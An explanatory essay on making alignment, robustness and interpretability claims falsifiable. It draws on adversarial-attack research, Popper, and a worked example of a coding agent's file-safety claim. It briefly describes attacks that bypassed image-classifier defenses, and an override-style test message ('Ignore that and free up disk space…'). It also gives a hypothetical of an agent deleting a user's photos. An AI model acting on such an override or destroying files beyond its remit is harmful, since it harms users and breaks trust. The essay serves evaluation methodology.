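# Making alignment and interpretability claims falsifiable like robustness claims

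## Why one example can refute a robustness claim

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. It is hard to say what that observation would be for many claims in machine learning, such as that a certain part of a neural network detects a certain concept, that a model cannot do a certain task, or that a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its developers intend. Falsifying claims is easier in research on adversarial robustness, which studies whether a model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. A critic in that field can sometimes settle a dispute by producing one altered input or one attack.

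### Adversarial examples and defenses

The standard setting is image classification. A classifier takes an image, represented as numbers for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have known since at least 2013 that small, deliberate changes to those numbers can make a neural network return the wrong label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an image that is close to an original image under a chosen measure of distance but that the classifier labels incorrectly. One common measure is the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. The most common limit in their tests is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256, which is too small a change for a person to see.

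Attackers find such images by search. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the image would push the network towards a mistake. The attack moves each number slightly in that direction, pulls back any number past the limit, and repeats. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 rounds.

A defense is any method meant to make these attacks fail. Some defenses clean up or scramble the image before it reaches the network. Adversarial training instead generates adversarial examples during training and trains the network to label them correctly.

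### One image and every allowed change

Take one image x with correct label y, and write f(x) for the label that the classifier returns. A robustness claim about this image has the form

for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: f(x + δ) = y

where δ is the change to the image (the perturbation) and ε is the largest change that the claim covers. The denial of this claim is

there is a δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

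A critic who presents one such δ has proved the second statement and so refuted the first. That δ is a counterexample, a concrete case that a claim covers and in which the claim is false. Checking it means measuring the change and running the classifier.

The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he observes that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. Statements about single cases can never establish a universal statement, but they can contradict one by modus tollens: if a theory implies a prediction and the prediction is false, the theory is false. A claim that something exists can be proved by one example, but failing to find an example doesn't refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives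 the example of unicorns, where not seeing one in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere. "This image has an adversarial example within ε" is also a claim of existence, so one successful attack proves it, but a failed attack does not disprove it.

A robustness claim remains unproven even after many attacks have failed to refute it. Each image in CIFAR-10, a common test set, consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can take only a dozen values within the limit the claim sets, the claim covers more than 10^3,000 variants of a single image. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe the difficulty in terms of probability. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Deliberate attacks are far better at finding failures than random trials,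 but they can also miss them, for different reasons.

At the 2018 ICLR conference, Xie and colleagues presented a defense that randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Under the strongest attack they tried, the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right, and they dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues then optimized a perturbation over the whole range of random resizings and reduced that accuracy to 0.0%, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.031. The earlier attack had failed to find harmful perturbations that already existed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the conference and found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", meaning they disrupted the gradients an attacker follows without removing the adversarial examples. They bypassed six of the seven completely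 and one partially.

A mathematical proof can establish a robustness claim, which failed attacks cannot do, because the set of allowed changes has exact boundaries, unlike the set of all swans. Athalye and colleagues set aside two defenses because they came with provable claims. But according to Carlini and colleagues, the exact calculation is possible in theory and usually intractable. Without a proof, a defender has only what Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, calls corroboration, meaning that the claim has withstood severe tests so far but the next test may overthrow it.

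Popper also denied that a disproof in empirical science is ever final, since a theory's supporters can always call the experiment unreliable or, as a later section discusses, adjust the theory afterward. Supporters have less room to do this in robustness research than in most fields, because a critic can publish the altered image and anyone with the model can check it. Critics still make mistakes. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about how machine learning corrects its errors, describes a group that first reported that the defense Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

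### What published claims assert

People often summarize all this as "one adversarial example breaks a defense". For most published defenses that is wrong. Athalye and colleagues offer a model of a complete and testable claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ distortion of 0.031, when the attacker has full access to the network. The 90% is a share of images. On a test set of 10,000 the claim comes to this:

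for at least 9,000 of the 10,000 images: for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.031, f(x + δ) = y

This claim is compatible with up to 1,000 misclassified images, so a single one doesn't refute it. An attack refutes it if at least 1,001 images are misclassified while every change stays within the limit. Images that the network gets wrong without any alteration count towards the total, because δ = 0 is an allowed change. A network with 95% ordinary accuracy therefore already has 500 of the 1,000 allowed errors before the attack starts.

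The attacker may also combine methods. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image against whichever attack does best on it. If one method fools the network on 600 images and a second fools it on 500 different ones, the total is 1,100 and the 90% claim is false, though neither method alone would have shown this.

Two of Athalye and colleagues' cases show that whether adversarial examples refute a claim depends on the accuracy it states. Thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each brightness value with a string of ones and zeros, was claimed to reach 80% accuracy at a limit of 0.031 when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% with the original attack, then reduced accuracy to 30% with their own. On 10,000 images, the claim allowed 2,000 errors, and the new attack caused about 7,000. Madry and colleagues' plain adversarial training kept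 47% accuracy under attack at the same limit. Athalye and colleagues wrote that their attacks "do not invalidate the claims in the paper", since the paper had not claimed higher accuracy. Both defenses failed on many images, but only thermometer encoding fell below its claimed accuracy.

A third case is less clear. Na and colleagues claimed only 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015 for a variant of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 15% and reported that they could not reduce the claim. Taken literally, a one-point shortfall refutes the claim, but they did not treat it as a refutation. Some tolerance is reasonable because a test set is normally a sample, and Carlini and colleagues define robustness as an average over the whole distribution the images come from. If the true accuracy is 90%, the standard error for samples of 10,000 images is 0.3 percentage points, or 30 images.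 So 1,001 errors refute a claim of 90% accuracy on those particular images but are almost no evidence against the same claim about images in general, for which about 1,060 errors would begin to count. Refuting an accuracy claim is therefore partly a statistical matter, unlike refuting a pointwise claim.

### Why the claim needs a threat model

Both kinds of claim depend on an exact list of what the attacker may do, which security researchers call a threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Depending on the setting, the attacker's goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. For example, the maker of a malware filter worries about malicious programs being labeled harmless, not about the reverse. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the network and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker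 can at most send queries and read the answers. Capabilities include the distance measure and ε.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense without a threat model is often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable. Suppose a paper says only that its classifier is robust. If there are no limits on the attacker, the claim is trivially false, since an attacker could corrupt the network's stored parameters or change the picture until it shows a different object. The defenders will answer that they did not mean such attacks. But if they never specified which attacks they meant, they can give the same answer to every later attack, so no experiment can refute the claim.

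Something similar happened with InstaHide, a method for protecting the privacy of training data. In a 2020 post that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Nicholas Carlini complained that its inventors called it private without defining the word, so nobody could claim to have broken it: "defining an attack necessarily requires a definition to break."

Critics also have to stay within the threat model. If a defender claims robustness to changes of at most 1.5 in L2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), a critic has to refute the claim with an adversarial example within that distance. Adversarial examples that are small by some other measure may show that the defense is of little practical use. Carlini and colleagues consider such work valuable but do not count it as a break.

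This gives defenders a reason to choose a convenient threat model, and Athalye and colleagues try to rule out some of the options. They think a compelling threat model at least lets the attacker know the network's design and training method and send it queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. A defense that can be broken in ten seconds is no more robust than one that can be broken in one second.

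A harder problem is that threat models limited to small pixel changes only loosely resemble real attackers, so few people cared about the exact claims that critics can refute. Carlini and colleagues concede the loose resemblance but defend using these threat models, because a model that isn't robust to small pixel changes almost certainly isn't robust to realistic attacks either. A successful attack with small pixel changes is therefore evidence that a model is vulnerable to realistic attacks, but a successful defense against small changes doesn't imply that the model is robust to realistic ones.

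### Why other researchers wanted the same standard

In the same year as the attacks on the ICLR defenses, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) described four habits that weaken papers across the field.

One habit is presenting speculation as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalization, a widely used training technique, attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", a change during training in the distribution of a network's internal signals. The paper never specified how to measure that change, so no measurement could contradict the explanation, and later work repeated it as fact. Another habit is failing to identify the source of an improvement. Melis and colleagues showed that a series of gains credited to new network designs came from better tuning of training settings. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design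 hardly modified since 1997, scored highest.

Lipton and Steinhardt borrow the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer for mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies. Their example is the paper on Adam, an algorithm for training networks. It included a convergence theorem for convex problems, although the paper mainly concerned non-convex ones, and the proof later turned out to be wrong. They also criticize misuse of language, as in the phrase "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". The classifier had achieved low error on test images from the same distribution as its training images, whereas dermatologists have to cope with varied circumstances that change unpredictably.

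Only some of these are failures of falsifiability. The Adam proof was precise enough for someone to find the error in it, and the first fair comparison showed that new network designs had been given too much credit. Both claims could be checked, but at first nobody had a reason to check them. Internal covariate shift is a clearer failure of falsifiability because there was nothing definite to check, and "dermatologist-level" combines a tested claim with a much broader one that the test did not cover. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They picked examples rather than counting how often the habits occur, included several from their own papers, and call it speculation that the habits are becoming more common.

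Others took up the demand for refutable claims in particular subfields, as Leavitt and Morcos did for interpretability, the study of how models compute their outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to change the conferences themselves. In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper, they proposed that the large machine learning conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own review standards, and that each accepted critique link to the paper it criticizes. They argue that peer review lets flawed work through (NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions that year) and that the conferences have no official way to correct the record, so critiques appear on social media or not at all. In one of their cases, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had looked good only because its authors had badly tuned the rival method, but he never published the finding because he thought the field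 would not value it.

They chose the word "refutations" over "reproducibility" because a result can reproduce while the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. Several papers had predicted that generative models would degrade rapidly as they trained on the output of earlier models. The experiments were sound, but each new model in them trained only on its predecessor's output. When models trained on a more realistic mixture of real and synthetic data, they degraded only slightly or not at all.

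Schaeffer and colleagues expect three objections: that good critiques already get published, that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, and that refutations can be wrong too. They answer the last two with strict review criteria and a right of reply for the original authors. The first objection is harder to judge because peer-reviewed evidence about what happens to critiques is scarce, and they acknowledge that their case for the track rests largely on anecdotes.

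NeurIPS has since adopted something milder. According to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the 2026 conference will include the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, as an official track on an experimental basis. Papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR, and confirmations of earlier results are as welcome as failures to reproduce them. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* states that a paper is never simply "reproducible" or "not". That is fair for most machine learning papers, which make many claims and rarely state what result would count as failure. But the thermometer encoding paper stated a number and a limit, so one attack was enough to show that the number was wrong.

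## How to rewrite a claim so that a counterexample could refute it

Suppose a company releases a coding agent, a language model that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer, and announces that the agent is "careful with users' files". A user reports that it emptied her photo folder. The company could answer that she had an old version, that her instructions were odd, that deleting the photos was a reasonable reading of her request, or that "careful" never meant "infallible". The announcement doesn't rule out any of these answers, so her report can't refute the claim.

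To make the announcement refutable, the company has to settle seven things before anyone tests it:

1. the object, meaning the exact system that the claim is about
2. the domain, meaning the set of inputs, tasks or settings over which the claim holds
3. the property that the claim asserts
4. the quantifier, meaning whether every case has the property, or some case, or a stated share of cases
5. the search budget, meaning the effort, access and tools that a critic may use
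6. the scorer, meaning the rule, program or panel that decides whether a case violates the claim
7. the result that would make the company withdraw the claim

A robustness claim with a full threat model and an accuracy figure already settles most of these points. For other claims, researchers usually have to settle them one by one.

### The object, the domain and the property

The object has to be something a critic can obtain and run. For the coding agent, that means one version of the model with its weights (the trained numbers that determine its behaviour), the standing instructions the company gives it, the tools it can use, and settings such as how randomly it chooses words. A product name is a poor choice because the company can change the model behind it. If a critic reports a failure, the author can then reply that the current version no longer does that.

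Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who propose defenses to release their code and the exact model they evaluated, since results on a different model may not be comparable. They report that when this wasn't done, in the study of the ICLR defenses, the attackers spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than evaluating them. Our imaginary company chooses release 2.1, with default instructions, tools and settings, and lets outsiders run a frozen copy.

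An author can define the domain by a list, a rule or a distribution. A list of 200 named tasks can be tested completely, but the developer can tune the system to those 200. A rule such as "every task that fits in one English message" includes tasks nobody has written yet, so critics can look for new counterexamples. A claim about rates needs a distribution, because "0.1% of cases" is undefined until someone specifies how to pick the cases. A domain is poorly defined if two informed people can't agree on whether a case belongs to it, or if the author adds an exception each time a case goes wrong.

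Users sometimes want files deleted, so the company's claim has to allow for that. If the company simply excluded those tasks, every dispute would become one about what the user wanted. Instead, it limits the claim to single English messages of at most 500 words that begin with the sentence "Change nothing outside this folder", and to a standard machine setup that it publishes. The claim now covers much less than "users' files" suggested, but anyone can check whether a message is in the domain.

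The word "careful" is also too vague to test. The instructions for screening scientific statements in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) would also work here. The screener asks whether a third party could decide yes or no without guessing, and rejects words like "better", "strong" and "effective" unless the statement says how to measure them. The company replaces "careful" with the claim that, after a run, every file in the user's home directory outside the project folder is byte-for-byte identical to what it was before.

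One can test whether a property is a poor replacement for the original word by looking for systems that have the property but plainly don't deserve the word. An agent that refuses every task leaves all files alone, and so does one that emails private documents to a stranger. The company's new property therefore covers only part of what a customer would understand by "careful", and customers would be wrong to assume the result covers the rest.

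### Every case, some case, or a share of cases

"The agent leaves other files alone" could mean always or nearly always, and what counts as evidence depends on which is meant. Each version in the table is about runs in the domain, and "damage" means a file outside the project folder changes or disappears.

| Form | Version of the claim | What refutes it | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every | No run causes damage | One run that causes damage | A proof, or a test of every case in a finite domain |
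| There is, can | Some run causes damage | Only a search of the whole domain | One run that causes damage |
| Rate | Fewer than 0.1% of runs cause damage | A sample with too many damaging runs, or a method that raises the rate, if the claim covers that method | No sample proves it, though a large clean one supports it |
| Comparison | Release 2.1 is more careful than release 2.0 | Nothing definite until the author picks one of the forms above | The same |

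A single case that proves a "there is" or "can" claim is called a witness. One damaging run is therefore a counterexample to the "every" version in the table and a witness for the "can" version. Popper put unlimited claims of existence outside empirical science because, as with the unicorns, no search can rule them out. But a claim of existence can be refuted if its domain is small enough to check completely. For example, if someone claims that at least one of 200 named tasks leads to damage, and the agent always behaves the same way on the same task, running each task once without damage refutes the claim.

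Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can lead to different runs. A claim about every possible run therefore includes runs with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. Such a claim may well be false for reasons nobody cares about, and claiming a rate would be more honest. But a rate can also be the wrong choice when each failure does serious harm. At a million runs a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% allows almost 1,000 damaging runs daily, and each one might delete someone's only copy of something. Averages have the same weakness. If each run gets a score between 0 and 1, one disastrous run moves an average over 10,000 runs by at most 0.0001.

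The company makes two claims. For most files, it claims a rate of damage below 0.1%. For the user's backup folder, where one loss could be a disaster and a software lock should stop the agent from writing, it claims that no run in the domain changes or deletes a file.

A comparison can have three meanings. "Release 2.1 is more careful than release 2.0" may mean that the new release causes no damage on any task where the old one caused none. A single task where only the new release causes damage would refute that. It may mean that the new release causes damage in a smaller share of runs on the same pool of tasks, which has to be tested with a sample of runs from each release. Or it may mean that on at least one task the old release causes damage and the new one doesn't. A single such task proves this version, but the claim is almost useless. An author who doesn't specify the meaning can later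 pick whichever version turns out to be true.

### How many clean runs support a rate claim

Suppose the company tests its rate claim on n messages, picked independently and at random from a pool, and sees no damage. If the true rate of damage is p, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^n

The company wants to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. So it needs enough runs that a system with a rate of exactly 0.1% would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time:

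(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That makes 2,995 runs. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, which gives 4,603 runs. In general, the number of runs n must be at least ln α / ln(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the claimed limit and α is the accepted risk of a false all-clear. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is, not how likely the claim is to be true.

The same arithmetic works for a claim that a model succeeds at some task less than 0.1% of the time, if we count successes instead of damaging runs. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) suggest that manipulation tests should give 99% confidence in a success rate below 0.1% on each task. The arithmetic gives the number of runs needed to meet that standard.

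Medical researchers have long had this problem with side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. Their shortcut is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for trials with more than 30 participants: if n people took the drug and none had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For 3,000 clean runs, that limit is 0.1%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a lower bound of zero when a sample contains no harmful outputs. The company therefore can't determine from 3,000 clean runs whether its rate is 0.05% or zero.

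Published safety tests are often too small to support claims about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to eight collections of test prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would still get a perfect result 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. The largest collection has 2,100, too few to support a failure-rate limit of 0.1% even at 95% confidence. A limit of 1% needs only 299 prompts with no harmful output, and seven of the eight collections are large enough for that. Clean results on the smaller sets still have some value if the developer states the limit they support, which for 520 prompts is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

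If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the company should expect about three damaging runs out of 2,995. Seven or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so seven are enough to refute the claim by the usual 5% standard. One to six would neither support nor refute it. A single damaging run would have refuted an "every" claim, but here it only means that the company planned too few runs. It would have needed about 4,740 to support the same limit with one damaging run allowed.

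Testers have to plan in advance for what they will do after a damaging run, because a tester who restarts the count each time will eventually get 2,995 clean runs in a row, even from a system whose rate of damaging runs is well over the limit. Testers who want to decide along the way when to stop need different formulas, such as those in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

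### How hard a critic may search

The formula is valid only if every run has the same chance of damage and no run's outcome affects another's. Random picks from a pool come close to this. A determined critic instead watches how the agent responds to each message and writes the next one accordingly, so the chance of damage changes from run to run and depends on earlier outcomes.

Suppose a tester has five ideas for tricking an agent and tries each in 599 wordings, and none of the 2,995 runs causes damage. If the wording makes no difference and each idea either works or doesn't, she has run only five trials. Even if she had sampled the ideas at random, five clean trials would rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. She instead picked ideas that looked promising, so her results give neither an upper nor a lower bound on the failure rate for ordinary users. A damaging run would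 still refute the claim that every run is harmless, because a counterexample doesn't depend on how she chose what to try.

Developers' own figures have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that zero and near-zero results in developers' reports count different things. An OpenAI figure refers to repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A Gemini report counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds, with the number of attempts depending on the challenge's complexity. None of these counts can go straight into the formula as independent trials. The unit matters because a success rate of 0.1% per attempt becomes about 3% per task if a task allows 30 independent attempts and one success is enough. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is even worse,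 since it may be rounded.

An author can define the critics' budget by access (whether they can read the weights or only send messages), effort, or permitted tools. For the "every" claim about backups, the budget determines how strongly a failed search supports the claim, but any violation refutes it, even one found outside the budget. "No tester found a violation in 40 hours" is a different claim, about the testers, and remains true if someone finds a violation in hour 41. Carlini and colleagues want critics to know how the defense works and adapt their attacks to it, and they consider tests with unadapted attacks very limited in use.

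A budget is too small if slightly more effort changes the result. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an attack and checking that it doesn't succeed more often. They also suggest attacking a deliberately broken model to check that the attack can find a flaw. The general reason comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing, which is that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed a flaw in it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this idea to prediction software. The company could remove the lock on the backup folder in one copy of the agent, without telling the testers which copy, and see whether they notice.

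Critics can also use adaptive search against a rate claim if the claim covers messages that a critic designs. The company's claim covers only messages from a pool, but suppose it had claimed a rate below 0.1% "whatever phrase a user adds". A critic could then try phrases until she found a promising one, fix its wording, and add it to 100 fresh messages picked at random. If the rate with that phrase were really below 0.1%, two or more damaging runs in 100 would occur less than once in 200 such tests. She needs the fresh sample because she chose the phrase for its results in the earlier runs.

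### The scorer and the terms of withdrawal

The scorer for the coding agent can be a short program that hashes every file before and after the run and lists the differences. Many claims need a more complex scorer. Judging whether an answer is rude or an explanation is misleading may take a panel of people or another language model. The author then has to fix the panel's instructions, or the exact model and its prompt, just as they fix the object of the claim.

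A scorer can raise false alarms or miss real damage, and the company can test for both. It can leave a machine idle and see whether the program reports changes, and it can damage some files itself and count how many the program catches. Missed damage weakens a clean result. If the program catches only half of the damaging runs, a true rate of 0.1% looks like 0.05%, and the company needs 5,990 clean runs instead of 2,995. Drug trials can miss side effects in the same way, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects before giving weight to a report of none.

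Borderline results cause fewer arguments if the author leaves a gap between the thresholds for "true" and "false". *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims that a particular prompt edit changes the frequency of a model behavior by at least 30 percentage points. For example, one claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes how often the model misstates the function's range. The scoring rule labels such a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. It discards results in between, which loses some experiments but prevents a small measurement error from switching a claim's label from true to false.

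Finally, the author decides what result would make them give up the claim. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, a 2026 paper on how AI systems handle evidence against what they already believe, includes a table listing what would weaken or falsify each of its claims. One claim is that predicting a simulated world well and identifying the mechanism behind it are different achievements. That claim would be given up if the cases where a system achieved one without the other disappeared under a corrected grading program. The entry is "Not claimed" where the experiments were unfinished.

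Deciding in advance how to interpret results can lead to weaker claims. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026), which concerns AI agents that run computer clusters, requires a written table of possible results and what follows from each before the experiments start. The paper concedes that its published claims are sometimes weaker than the data could have supported under a framing chosen later, but accepts this because it sees the alternative as a literature of unfalsifiable claims. Deciding in advance can also help. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability paper that set numerical thresholds before its analysis, credits them with three of its most useful results, because a claim that missed its threshold had failed in a specific way and nobody could quietly replace it with a weaker one.

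A withdrawal condition is worthless if no possible run could meet it, or if the author already knows that the system passes. The company publishes its terms before testing:

> Release 2.1, with its default instructions, tools and settings, never changes or deletes a file in the backup folder, and it changes or deletes other files in the home directory outside the project folder in fewer than 0.1% of runs. Both claims cover single English messages of at most 500 words that begin "Change nothing outside this folder", run on our standard machine. Our published program decides whether a file has changed. Anyone may test the first claim with any such message for as long as they like, and we will withdraw it after one confirmed violation. To test the second claim, we will run 2,995 messages picked at random from a published pool. We will claim 95% confidence if no run changes or deletes any of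 those other files, withdraw the claim if seven or more runs do, and otherwise report that the test was inconclusive.

The rewritten claims are longer than "careful with users' files", but the user with the empty photo folder can now tell whether her case refutes them. If her message was in the range, her case is one damaging run, which isn't enough to refute the rate claim. The backup claim doesn't cover photos, so her case doesn't refute that either.

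### When someone reports a counterexample

Suppose a tester reports a run in which a file vanished from the backup folder. Before the company withdraws its claim, someone has to check whether the case is inside the claim's domain, whether the agreed scorer counts it as a failure, and whether it happens again when the run is repeated.

Checking whether a test case falls within the claim's domain can favor either the tester or the company. Suppose the tester's message began with the required sentence and then continued, "Ignore that and free up disk space wherever you can." The company will feel cheated, but the message meets every condition it published. The company can exclude such messages in a new claim, and a later section covers the drawbacks of narrowing claims this way. Critics can also get the domain wrong. Suvrit Sra's *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026), which collects counterexamples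 that AI systems found to mathematical conjectures, mentions a reported disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture. The disproof is allegedly invalid because the AI system used a kind of group that the conjecture doesn't cover, without saying so. Sra admits a counterexample to the collection only if the refuted statement was public before anyone looked for one, the original hypotheses and quantifiers are intact, and others can verify the result independently.

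In mathematics, the scorer is often plain arithmetic. One entry answers a question from a 2009 problem list about whether certain coefficients of a polynomial always stay within a bound. GPT-5 found a polynomial whose coefficient is 7,125 where the bound is 6,405, so the answer is no. Sra notes that the same polynomial does not answer two neighbouring questions on the list, because it satisfies the conditions they ask about. For the backup folder, the tester runs the company's program on the saved files. If it reports no change, she has not refuted the claim as published, though she may have found a fault in the program worth reporting separately.

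It is harder to judge whether a failure recurs when the system behaves partly at random. Popper wouldn't count a theory as falsified by a few stray events that nobody could reproduce, but a real fault may be rare. If the tester's message leads to a deletion in 2% of runs, then 50 repeat runs will all be clean 36% of the time. By the same formula for clean runs, it takes 149 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing the deletion again. Ten clean repeats are therefore very weak grounds for a company to declare the report unfounded. Complete logs, including the random numbers used to generate the model's outputs, can make the original run repeatable and remove the need for most of these repeats.

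### What else a failed test might mean

A case that passes all three checks still doesn't prove that the agent is at fault. The prediction that the backup folder would stay unchanged depended on the claim about the agent, but also on the assumptions that the machine was running release 2.1, that the fingerprint program worked, and that no other software touched the folder. If a file is gone, either the claim or at least one of these assumptions is false. For example, the standard machine might have a scheduled clean-up program that deletes old backups.

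Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation, only a whole group of them, and that a failed prediction doesn't show which one is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. One of his examples is Otto Wiener's test of F. E. Neumann's hypothesis that polarized light vibrates parallel to the plane of polarization. Wiener used the hypothesis to predict a pattern of light and dark bands, did not find it, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But the prediction also assumed that brightness measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by assuming that brightness measures potential energy instead.

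Duhem confined the argument to physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge, so that a person can keep any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough others. The entry also gives two cases showing that blaming another assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but that failed, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until general relativity.

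Wiener's case shows why it helps to fix the scorer beforehand. His opponents could save Neumann's hypothesis by changing what brightness measures after they knew the result. The coding company has given up that option because its claim is about what the program reports. Once a file is missing, it can't say that fingerprints are a poor measure of damage. This rules out the easiest excuse, which is to dispute what the words meant. The company could still blame its assumptions about the machine, the other software or the program's own correctness.

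The company can examine those one at a time. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking him apart, rather than a watchmaker, who can take out each wheel and inspect it. People who test software are often in the watchmaker's position. If the company blames the clean-up program, it can remove that program and run the tester's message again, as many times as the arithmetic requires. If backups still disappear, the excuse has failed, as the Vulcan hypothesis did. If they stop disappearing, the company has good evidence that the agent was not the cause, though it still has to assume that removing the clean-up program changed nothing else that matters.

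## Interpretability claims about what a component does

Interpretability researchers can inspect the individual components of a neural network to support claims such as "this neuron detects curves". This claim leaves open how reliably the neuron must respond to curves, whether it may respond to anything else, and what should happen to the network's output if the neuron is removed.

A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from the previous layer into one number, its activation. A layer of 512 neurons turns each input into a list of 512 activations. Networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers also study directions, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations. They have a few standard experiments for finding out what a neuron or direction does:

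- Ablation sets an activation to zero, or to its average value, and runs the network again.
- Activation patching records activations while the network processes one input and inserts them while it processes another.
- Probing trains a small classifier to predict a property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive, from the activations.

Ablation and patching change the computation, so they can show that a component affects the output. A probe only reads the activations and may find information that the network never uses. A successful probe therefore does not guarantee an explanation's faithfulness, which is the degree to which the explanation matches the computation the model performs.

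### Saliency maps

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field has relied too much on intuition. They say the main impediment is that researchers propose too few specific, falsifiable hypotheses and don't state what they should expect to see if a hypothesis is wrong. The other impediments they name are the appeal of visualizations, poorly verified methods, and a lack of quantification and of controlled experiments with the people explanations are supposed to help.

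Their first case study is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the network's decision. If a map highlights the ears in a photo of a cat, a reader would conclude that the network recognized the cat by its ears.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing all of a network's trained weights with random ones and making the maps again. They also made maps for networks trained on shuffled labels. Many of the methods gave nearly the same maps for these networks as for a normally trained one, although they had not learned what a cat looks like. An edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a network, often gave very similar results.

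The random weights and the edge detector are null controls, which show what the measurement would give if the hypothesis were false. If a map looks the same without the trained network, it isn't evidence about what the network learned. Leavitt and Morcos also explain why the maps were convincing. Gradient-based methods tend to emphasize edges, which draw people's eyes, so the maps look sensible whether or not they reflect the model.

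Some requirements for saliency methods are strict enough that a single counterexample shows a method fails them. Sundararajan and colleagues required that if two inputs differ in one feature and the network's predictions for them differ, the map must mark that feature as important. They also required identical maps for two networks that always give the same outputs. They found that many methods failed. But these requirements apply to the method in general, so a method that meets both could still be wrong about whether a cat's ears mattered to a particular prediction.

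The claim that saliency maps help people is a separate one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues asked people to predict a model's answers to questions about pictures, and found that giving them the maps did not improve their predictions. A later study by Alqaraawi and colleagues found a weak improvement.

### Class-selective neurons

The second case study concerns single neurons. Researchers often illustrate what a neuron does with the picture that activates it most. Leavitt and Morcos use an example from Ferenc Huszár to show how this can mislead. If a neuron responds to random static, a program that searches for the input that activates it most may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

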